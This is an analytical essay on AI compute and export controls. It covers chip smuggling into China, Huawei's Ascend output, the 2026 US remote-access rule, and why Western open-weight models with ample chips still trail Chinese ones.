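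Analysts add up different chips in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes this method and notes that arithmetic speed alone gives an incomplete picture. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of the country's total, implying a total of about 2 million. Google alone has around 5 million, a quarter of the world's supply, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*.

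Nvidia sold some of China's chips legally. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, for example. Nvidia also sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the spring of 2025. At an assumed price of $12,000 each, that is about 380,000 chips, but together they do only as much 16-bit arithmetic as 57,000 H100s. They add much more to China's serving capacity than to its pretraining capacity.

Chinese developers gained access to newer chips by renting them abroad instead of importing them. A Reuters report in The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), cites a New York Times finding that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in the Malaysian state of Johor. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*, summarises press accounts that Nvidia chips outside China were decisive in the development of Kimi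 K3. By those accounts, the leading open-weight developer depended on hardware that it could not legally have imported.

Smuggling shows up in trade statistics. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. If the $3.2 billion difference was spent on eight-chip servers at $400,000 each, it would account for about 64,000 chips, or a tenth of Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips, and the rest would have to come by other routes.

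SemiAnalysis gives a larger total. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts per H100, including cooling, that much power would run about 1.1 million H100s, which is within Epoch AI's range. Part of the evidence is that the value of servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports exporting to China. The paper acknowledges that this mismatch has an innocent cause, since China records a server's country of origin and Taiwan records its destination, and that many of these servers contain no restricted chips. Its stronger evidence is that servers sent through Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than an ordinary server costs.

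Both estimates are indirect, and neither shows how many smuggled chips went to AI developers. Black-market prices suggest that smuggled chips were getting harder to buy by late 2026. The price of a rack of B300 chips had risen to $2.8 million, according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026).

### Huawei's Ascend chips

Huawei, China's best-known maker of AI chips, sells them under the name Ascend. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* puts the Ascend 910B at a third of the speed and a third of the price of Nvidia's H100, so the two chips offered the same arithmetic per dollar. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown silicon suppliers gain traction* reports that the later 910C comes close to the H100 in arithmetic speed but has somewhat less memory bandwidth. It finds Chinese chips competitive for serving models but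 not yet for training them.

The 950PR, from 2026, is harder to rank. Tom's Hardware places it between the H100 and the H200 but says it trails the H200 in both arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth. Because the H100 and H200 have the same processor, the 950PR would then be slower than the H100 at arithmetic too.

Quantity is a bigger problem than quality for Chinese AI chips, and the main shortage is in the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that the processors need. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, can process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and could make tens of millions of Ascend processors a year if it made nothing else. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company was producing HBM in volume by November 2026, and Huawei hasn't named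 the source of the HBM it ships.

According to Epoch AI, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as Huawei in 2026 and gets nearly three times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Together, these put Huawei's output of computing power at about half a percent of Nvidia's. By 2028, Nvidia's HBM advantage falls to 11 times as Chinese production grows, but its advantage in computing power per gigabyte rises to 9 times, so Huawei's output is still only about 1% of Nvidia's. If Huawei also smuggled in ten times its domestic HBM supply that year, its output would reach about 11% of Nvidia's.

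Huawei expects $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, only a little more than Anthropic spent on computing in the third quarter. Huawei admits that supply can't keep up with demand, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026). It has also moved the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, forward by nine months, so that chip could now appear in early 2027 instead of at the end of the year. But a better design won't help much if Huawei can't get the memory to build it in large numbers.

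A few developers have trained models on Ascend chips. Huawei used about 6,000 of them in 2025 to train Pangu Ultra MoE, which has 718 billion parameters, and reported results comparable to those of DeepSeek-R1, which was then four months old. Z.ai says it trained GLM-Image, an image generator released in January 2026, entirely on Ascend hardware. But the Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train R1's successor on Ascend chips, met persistent technical problems, and returned to Nvidia chips for training while using Ascend for serving.

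Serving has gone better. DeepSeek tested V4's method of splitting experts across many chips on both Nvidia and Huawei Ascend hardware, and The AI Track lists demand for V4 among the reasons for Huawei's growing sales. Bernstein analysts thought Nvidia's share of the Chinese market could fall from 66% in 2024 to about 8%. That would be a commercial success for Huawei, but Chinese developers could still have fewer chips than they want.

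### The remote-access rule

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says its November rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing controls (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). According to an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if the supplier knows that the site will provide more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance) to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Linked data centres count as one. The rule also applies when an operator changes customers after buying the chips.

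Data centres that were already above the limit have until February 17, 2027 to get a licence. BIS imposed a separate licence requirement on chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. US-based companies are exempt from that requirement if they file monthly reports, according to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*.

The 12 million limit equals about 750 H100s or 330 B200s, by Cornelißen's count. Assuming 16-bit arithmetic at 40% of peak speed, as before, 750 H100s would need nearly four months to pretrain Kimi K2. Kimi K3 would take between one year and just over two, depending on how many tokens Moonshot trained it on. Training in 8-bit arithmetic would halve these times.

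Serving and small experiments fit under the limit more easily because a developer can spread them over many separate data centres. A site with 330 B200s could run five of the 64-chip groups that Moonshot recommends for K3. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese developers may respond by training at home and serving from abroad. Training, which needs the most computing, would then take place in China, where the best chips are hardest to get.

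Companies have become more cautious than the rule requires. Downing reports that Nvidia had already told its overseas partners to keep at least 51% of their capacity for non-Chinese customers. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that after the rule came out, chip sellers began refusing to supply cloud companies that rented any capacity to Chinese firms. Banks have paused loans for some data-centre projects, and SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of delayed or cancelled cloud business.

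American developers may gain some of the capacity that Chinese companies lose. The Business Times reports that Asian data centres were approaching US clients to replace Chinese ones. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can still legally get around the rule by building data centres inside the United States and using them from abroad. BIS can also grant licences, but nobody yet knows how many.

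### The delays reported in November 2026

A week after the rule took effect, Reuters reported that two leading open-weight developers were having difficulty. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to twelve or more if it loses all overseas computing, people familiar with the matter said. K3 came out in July 2026, so K4 would then arrive around the middle of 2027 instead of in January. Moonshot is especially exposed because it rents the chips it trains on (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). It has been looking for capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers.

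Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, in November but missed the date. Z.ai then hoped to finish by the end of the year, but one person told Reuters that the new rule could delay the release to the first quarter of 2027 or later. On November 23 the company released GLM-5.4, which has a new design built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. Z.ai says GLM-5.4 performs as well as models with two to three trillion parameters.

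All the accounts of delays come from unnamed people, and Moonshot's longest projected delay would occur only if it lost all its overseas access, which had not happened. Neither company immediately answered Reuters' request for comment. People close to these companies may also have reasons to exaggerate the damage, for instance to persuade Chinese officials or investors that the companies need help.

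The rule can't be the main reason Z.ai missed its November date. It took effect on the 19th, and existing data centres had another 90 days to get licences. One of Reuters' sources partly blamed better safeguards against distillation, which OpenAI and Anthropic had been tightening. A person familiar with Moonshot said these safeguards had also slowed that company's work, and that it had begun distilling models from Google and Meta instead. Training a model four times as large as the last one can also take longer than planned for purely technical reasons.

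### Have the controls worked?

Those who think the controls hold Chinese developers back can point to Moonshot, which had to turn away subscribers in July, before the latest rule. They also argue that the effect grows with time. Chips last several years, so a company can keep using those it bought before a ban, but it falls further behind with every new generation it can't buy. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* makes this argument and estimates that exporting 3 million H200s to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

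An H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100, so 3 million H200s would raise China's stock from about 2 million H100-equivalents to 5 million. If Chinese developers' computing grew in proportion, the increase would equal about four and a half months of progress, compared with a present lag of about five and a half months. This assumes, as before, that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year and that the followers' computing grows fourfold. The calculation is crude because many of the chips would go to uses other than training, but it suggests the controls could account for much of the lag.

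Critics of this view point out that open-weight models did not fall steadily further behind as BIS tightened the controls in 2023, 2024 and 2025. The ten models that set open-weight records between May 2025 and July 2026 all came out after BIS restricted the H20, and the last five lagged by about the same amount on average as the first five. Some go further and argue that the controls backfired, because Chinese engineers learned to use limited hardware more efficiently and Huawei gained customers that would otherwise have bought from Nvidia.

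The steady lag is weaker evidence about the effect of export controls than it looks, because Chinese developers could still get American hardware. A third of China's computing power may have come from smuggled chips, and Moonshot may have developed K3 on rented ones. The lag is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if Chinese developers lost that access, and it doesn't show how small the gap would have been without any controls.

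The claim that the controls backfired is partly right about efficiency, since DeepSeek designed V3 around the H800's slow links. But closed developers can also use the methods DeepSeek publishes. Gaining customers doesn't let Huawei make more chips while it is short of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The extra revenue could help pay for a Chinese HBM industry, though, which would make the claim stronger towards the end of the decade.

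### What to expect in 2027

If the controls are effective, the lag should grow in 2027. The table gives rough estimates of the lag if the follower's computing power grows more slowly or distillation stops helping, using the earlier formula for a follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power.

| Yearly growth in the follower's computing | Distillation worth a factor of three | No gain from distillation |
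|---|---|---|
| Fourfold | 5.8 months | 11.1 months |
| Twofold | 8.1 months | 15.4 months |
| None | 13.2 months | 25.2 months |

Losing the benefit of distillation has nearly as large an effect as losing all growth in computing power. Chinese developers face tighter limits on both at the same time, so a longer lag in 2027 would not by itself show that the chip controls caused it.

Closed developers will meanwhile be using new data centres. Nesov guesses 1.5 × 10^27 operations for the next large Claude model, which is 70 to 155 times the estimates for K3's pretraining. Slower releases would also increase the lag. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on the Progress Index when its weights came out in November. If no better open-weight model appeared before July 1, 2027, the running lag would reach 303 days, though other developers will probably release one before then.

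If the controls have little effect, Moonshot will find enough chips in Europe, in small separate data centres or on the black market to release K4 in early 2027, and the lag will stay between three and seven months. Those who think the controls have spurred Chinese chipmaking should also expect a Chinese developer to pretrain a record-setting open-weight model on domestic chips.

Comparing Moonshot with Z.ai may help to separate the effect of losing overseas computing from that of better safeguards against distillation. The safeguards affect both companies, but Moonshot trains on rented chips abroad, while Z.ai has partly opened its own data centre, which runs on Chinese chips. The loss of overseas computing is the more likely explanation if Moonshot's releases slip much further than Z.ai's, and the safeguards are more likely if both slip by about the same amount.

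## Do open-weight models from companies with ample chips do better?

Amazon, Nvidia, Meta, Google and Mistral can buy the advanced chips that US law keeps from Moonshot, but as of December 2026 they don't publish the best open-weight models. Raschka puts the best Chinese open-weight model about three months ahead of the best American one. This suggests that a shortage of chips isn't the main reason open-weight models trail closed ones, but it is only a rough test because the companies differ in many other ways.

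### Amazon Ergo and its rivals

Amazon's Ergo is the strongest Western open-weight model. On AI SWE, a coding test that Amazon built from work in its own businesses, Ergo passed 65% of the tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85%. The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) puts Ergo's cost at a tenth of Opus 5.5's. Amazon gives an average of $1.41 per task for Ergo, so Opus 5.5 would cost around $14. When the cost of failed attempts is included, each passed task costs about $2.20 with Ergo and $16.50 with Opus 5.5, which makes Opus 5.5 less than eight times as expensive.

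The table shows some of the scores Amazon published. DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench 4.0 are public coding tests, and AutomationBench-AA covers professional work.

| Model | Country | AI SWE | DeepSWE | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | AutomationBench-AA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | 58.6 | 77.9 | 63.3 | 73.3 |
| Ergo | United States | 65.4 | 74.2 | 46.2 | 70.0 |
| GLM 5.3 | China | 44.3 | 69.5 | 36.9 | 62.2 |
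| Inkling 2 Small | United States | 51.3 | 67.3 | 12.9 | 45.6 |
| Mistral Large 4 | France | 39.4 | 59.1 | 30.1 | 57.8 |
| Muse Spark Open | United States | 28.1 | 56.6 | 5.1 | 49.7 |
| Beam | United States | 26.4 | 42.0 | 4.5 | 48.5 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | United States | 4.1 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | United States | 85.3 | 71.3 | 65.2 | 69.5 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro clearly beat Amazon's Ergo on DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench 4.0, and beat it by less than a point on a third public coding test. Ergo won on a fourth public test and on all three of Amazon's private tests. Kimi may be better tuned to public benchmarks, or Ergo may be better at the kind of work Amazon does, since Amazon both trained it and wrote the private tests. Amazon says it kept the test data out of training, but it could still have trained Ergo on similar tasks.

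Nvidia has no trouble getting chips, yet its Nemotron 3 Ultra scored close to zero on all four tests. Amazon's test setup can't fully explain these low scores, because the AutomationBench-AA score comes from an independent leaderboard. Nemotron scored much higher on GDPval-AA, another test of professional work, where it got 78.7 and Ergo got 86.2.

Mistral reported a higher score for Large 4 than Amazon did. When it released the model's weights in late October, it reported 41% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, ahead of GLM-5.3 at 40% and Kimi K3 at 21%. Amazon's 30% is closer to the 28% that Mistral reported for an earlier preview, so Amazon may have tested a different version or setting. Human graders also preferred Large 4's code to that of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 on 64% of prompts. But Moonshot published the stronger K3.1 Pro within a week. *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent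 tests* (Downing, 2026) reports that the preview scored 38 on Artificial Analysis's broader index, behind models from four Chinese developers. K3.1 Pro scored 55 that month. *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026) calls Large 4 "mid-pack".

### How much computing did these companies use?

A company that can buy chips doesn't necessarily use many of them on one model. *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam* (Fortune, 2026) reports that Reflection AI, a New York company founded in 2024, agreed to pay $6.3 billion for access to Nvidia's GB300 chips. That is more than Moonshot raised from investors in May and July. But *Reflection AI发布开放权重模型Beam，主攻编程与推理任务* (Huxiu, 2026) reports that Beam has 23 billion active parameters and was pretrained on 23.8 trillion tokens. By the 6ND rule, that took 3.3 × 10^24 operations, about as many as Kimi K2 a year earlier and at most a third of the estimates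 for K3.

Reflection used far more compute for Beam's reinforcement learning than for its pretraining. The reinforcement learning ran on 10,500 GB300s for four weeks, or 7.1 million chip-hours, and generated over 100 million attempts. Pretraining would take about 1 million chip-hours on similar chips running at 40% of peak speed. Even so, Reflection places Beam level with GLM-5.2 and behind Kimi K3. The reinforcement learning may have improved Beam's efficiency instead, since Reflection says Beam needs only a quarter to a third as many tokens as models such as GLM-5.3 on reasoning tasks of similar difficulty.

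Mistral's run was larger. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, describes about two months of training on 4,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips. At 40% of peak 16-bit speed, the chips could perform nearly 2 × 10^25 operations in that time, close to the upper estimate for K3. The real total is probably lower, because using that much compute to pretrain a model with 49 billion active parameters would take more than 60 trillion tokens, while DeepSeek used 45 trillion for V4.1 Flash.

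Amazon estimates that Ergo's base model is 19.6 times as efficient as Kimi K2's on code and 5.9 times as efficient on documents, according to *Amazon launches Ergo, a cost-effective open-weights AI model* (Paul, 2026). Moonshot claims only a 2.5-fold improvement from K2 to K3. These figures probably aren't comparable, because a developer can raise efficiency on code by training on a larger share of code. If they were, Ergo's lower scores would suggest a much smaller training run than K3's.

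Meta used far more computing than its Chinese rivals. Its Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, led open-weight models in July 2024, which fits the chip explanation. But DeepSeek-V3 matched it five months later with far less computing.

Meta did not regain the lead with Llama 4. The two models it released in April 2025 were not reasoning models, even though DeepSeek-R1 had come out more than two months earlier. Meta also announced Behemoth, a much larger model with 288 billion active parameters, but never released it. Training Behemoth on 30 trillion tokens, roughly what Meta reported for Llama 4, would take 5.2 × 10^25 operations, more than twice the upper estimate for K3. Behemoth is the best evidence that a very large training run doesn't guarantee a leading open-weight model.

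### Keeping the best model closed

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b on August 5, 2025, two days before GPT-5. It scored about 9 ECI points below GPT-5, or nearly eight months of progress at the frontier's recent pace, and about 5 points below Alibaba's best open-weight Qwen3 model, from July. OpenAI had plenty of chips and had already finished a better model, so a shortage of computing power can't explain the difference. Gpt-oss-120b has only about 5 billion active parameters and fits on a single 80-gigabyte chip, which makes it cheap to run but leaves it well behind GPT-5.

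Google has even more chips, but its open-weight Gemma models are small, such as one with 31 billion parameters. Lambert says they rival Alibaba's small Qwen models in popularity. The Gemma models do not compete with Kimi K3 and are weak evidence of what Google could publish.

Meta now works in a similar way, though with larger open models. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active (Meta, 2026, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*). Meta keeps its more advanced model, Muse Wonder, closed. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, gave security and performance as reasons for generally withholding the most advanced technology (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). By the companies' own scores, neither Muse Spark Open nor Reflection's Beam matches the top Chinese models on Terminal-Bench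 2.1 (Marshall, 2026, *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*).

OpenAI, Google and Meta's open-weight models therefore lag in large part because the companies choose to hold back stronger ones. That doesn't explain the results from Amazon, Mistral or Reflection, since none of them is known to have a much stronger model in reserve.

### Why companies publish or withhold weights

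Some companies publish weights to sell something else. Fried (2026), in *Amazon is entering the AI price wars*, points out that Amazon can give Ergo away and still earn money by running it. Customers may run Ergo elsewhere, but Amazon designs its models and chips together, which can make its cloud especially attractive for running Ergo. Nvidia benefits when more companies need chips to run models. According to HKU SPACE's *NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Ultra now available on Amazon SageMaker JumpStart*, Nemotron 3 Ultra is optimised for NVFP4, Nvidia's own 4-bit number format, which makes it faster and cheaper to host. Lambert thinks Alibaba's small models also help its cloud business, by attracting developers.

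Open weights can also win customers who distrust a foreign supplier. A company outside China can run Kimi on its own servers without sending data to China. Reflection is targeting Western companies and governments that won't or can't use Chinese models (Capelouto and Gold, 2026, *Reflection AI unveils an open-source Western answer to Chinese labs*). Mistral appeals to European customers who want control over their AI, and to businesses worried about losing access to closed models (Nolan, 2026, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*).

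That worry has some basis. In July, Florian Brand told Lambert that staff at the model-sharing site Hugging Face had tried to analyse an attack on the site with GPT and Claude, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests. The staff instead used a GLM model, which was less capable but good enough for the analysis.

The main commercial reason to withhold weights is to recover the cost of research. Some developers publish their weights and try to recover that cost through licence terms, as with Ergo and Kimi K3. Meta and Mistral also attach their own terms, and Brand says MiniMax has repeatedly tightened its licence.

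Safety is another reason to withhold weights, because others can train away a published model's safeguards. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tested how dangerous hostile fine-tuning could make it. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training. But safety and profit are often reasons for the same decision, so it is hard to tell how much a company's stated concern about safety affected its choice.

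### Companies that changed course

Meta has changed direction more than once. In July 2024, Mark Zuckerberg argued in an essay called "Open Source AI is the Path Forward" that open models would protect privacy, let outsiders check them for problems and help Meta improve them. Epoch AI describes later reports that Meta had discussed dropping Behemoth for a closed model and planned to keep its next model, code-named Avocado, closed too. Meta returned to open weights in August 2026 with a small model called Glimmer, followed by Muse Spark Open in October, but it no longer released the weights of its best model.

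Baidu was committed to closed models until DeepSeek released R1. It then published the weights of ERNIE 4.5 and cited DeepSeek as a reason. A rival's free model can make it harder to charge for a similar closed one, so a company may lose less revenue by publishing its weights once rivals have published theirs.

Alibaba built its reputation on open-weight Qwen models, but it kept Qwen3-Max closed in 2025 and seemed to be moving further toward closed models in early 2026. In July it announced that its next large model would be open-weight. Lambert connects the announcement to a speech that month in which President Xi Jinping committed China to openness in AI. Commercial pressure may have mattered too, since Kimi K3 had just come out.

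Amazon had sold its Nova models as closed. Its Nova Forge service let customers start from partly trained versions of Nova and mix in their own data, but Amazon did not publish the weights. Ergo came about a year later. Any count of "open" and "closed" laboratories can therefore go out of date quickly, and the lag of open-weight models depends partly on business decisions unrelated to the quality of the models.

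### Experience, focus and distillation

Lambert thinks American companies have underestimated how much experience it takes to train a model that people want to use. On a trip to China, he and Brand found teams of two or three hundred people, mostly in their mid-twenties, working on one main model with few distractions. Lambert also suspects that Chinese labs get more capability for their money, though he doesn't know whether the cause is training, lower pay, subsidies or the easier task of catching up.

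Ergo fits this explanation fairly well. Matt Wood, Amazon's cloud AI chief, told Fried that it was the first product of a model "production line" Amazon had begun building about 11 months earlier. Ergo reached second place among open-weight models in that time, which suggests that money, chips and a large engineering staff can make up for a late start quite quickly. In July, Lambert had predicted that an American company, most likely Nvidia, Thinking Machines or Reflection, would join the leading open-weight group by late November, and Amazon joined it on December 1.

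Limits on distillation could also hold Western developers back. An American company that broke OpenAI's or Anthropic's terms by training on their models' outputs would be easier to sue than a Chinese one. Reflection says it used no distillation for Beam. By the earlier formula, a follower with a tenth of the leader's computing loses about five months if it gives up a threefold gain from distillation, which is more than the three months between Ergo and Kimi K3.1 Pro. But Western developers can keep some of that gain by training on the outputs of Chinese open-weight models where the licences allow it.

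Different explanations apply to different companies. OpenAI and Google chose to publish weaker models, Reflection pretrained a fairly small one, and Amazon was new to this kind of work. Nobody can work out how much each cause contributes, because there are only about eight Western developers and any two of them differ in more than one respect.

Nvidia and Meta had plenty of chips and still fell behind Moonshot, which is evidence that chips alone aren't enough. But these cases don't show that chips are unimportant. Moonshot seems to have used more computing to pretrain K3 than Reflection used for Beam, despite the export controls, so legal access to chips is a poor measure of the computing behind a model. The companies with the largest research budgets also keep their best models closed, so a comparison of open-weight models leaves those out.

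Amazon's next model will be a better test than Ergo of whether ample chips help, because its team will have more experience and the same access to chips. If it still trails Chinese models trained with less computing power, inexperience will be a weaker explanation.
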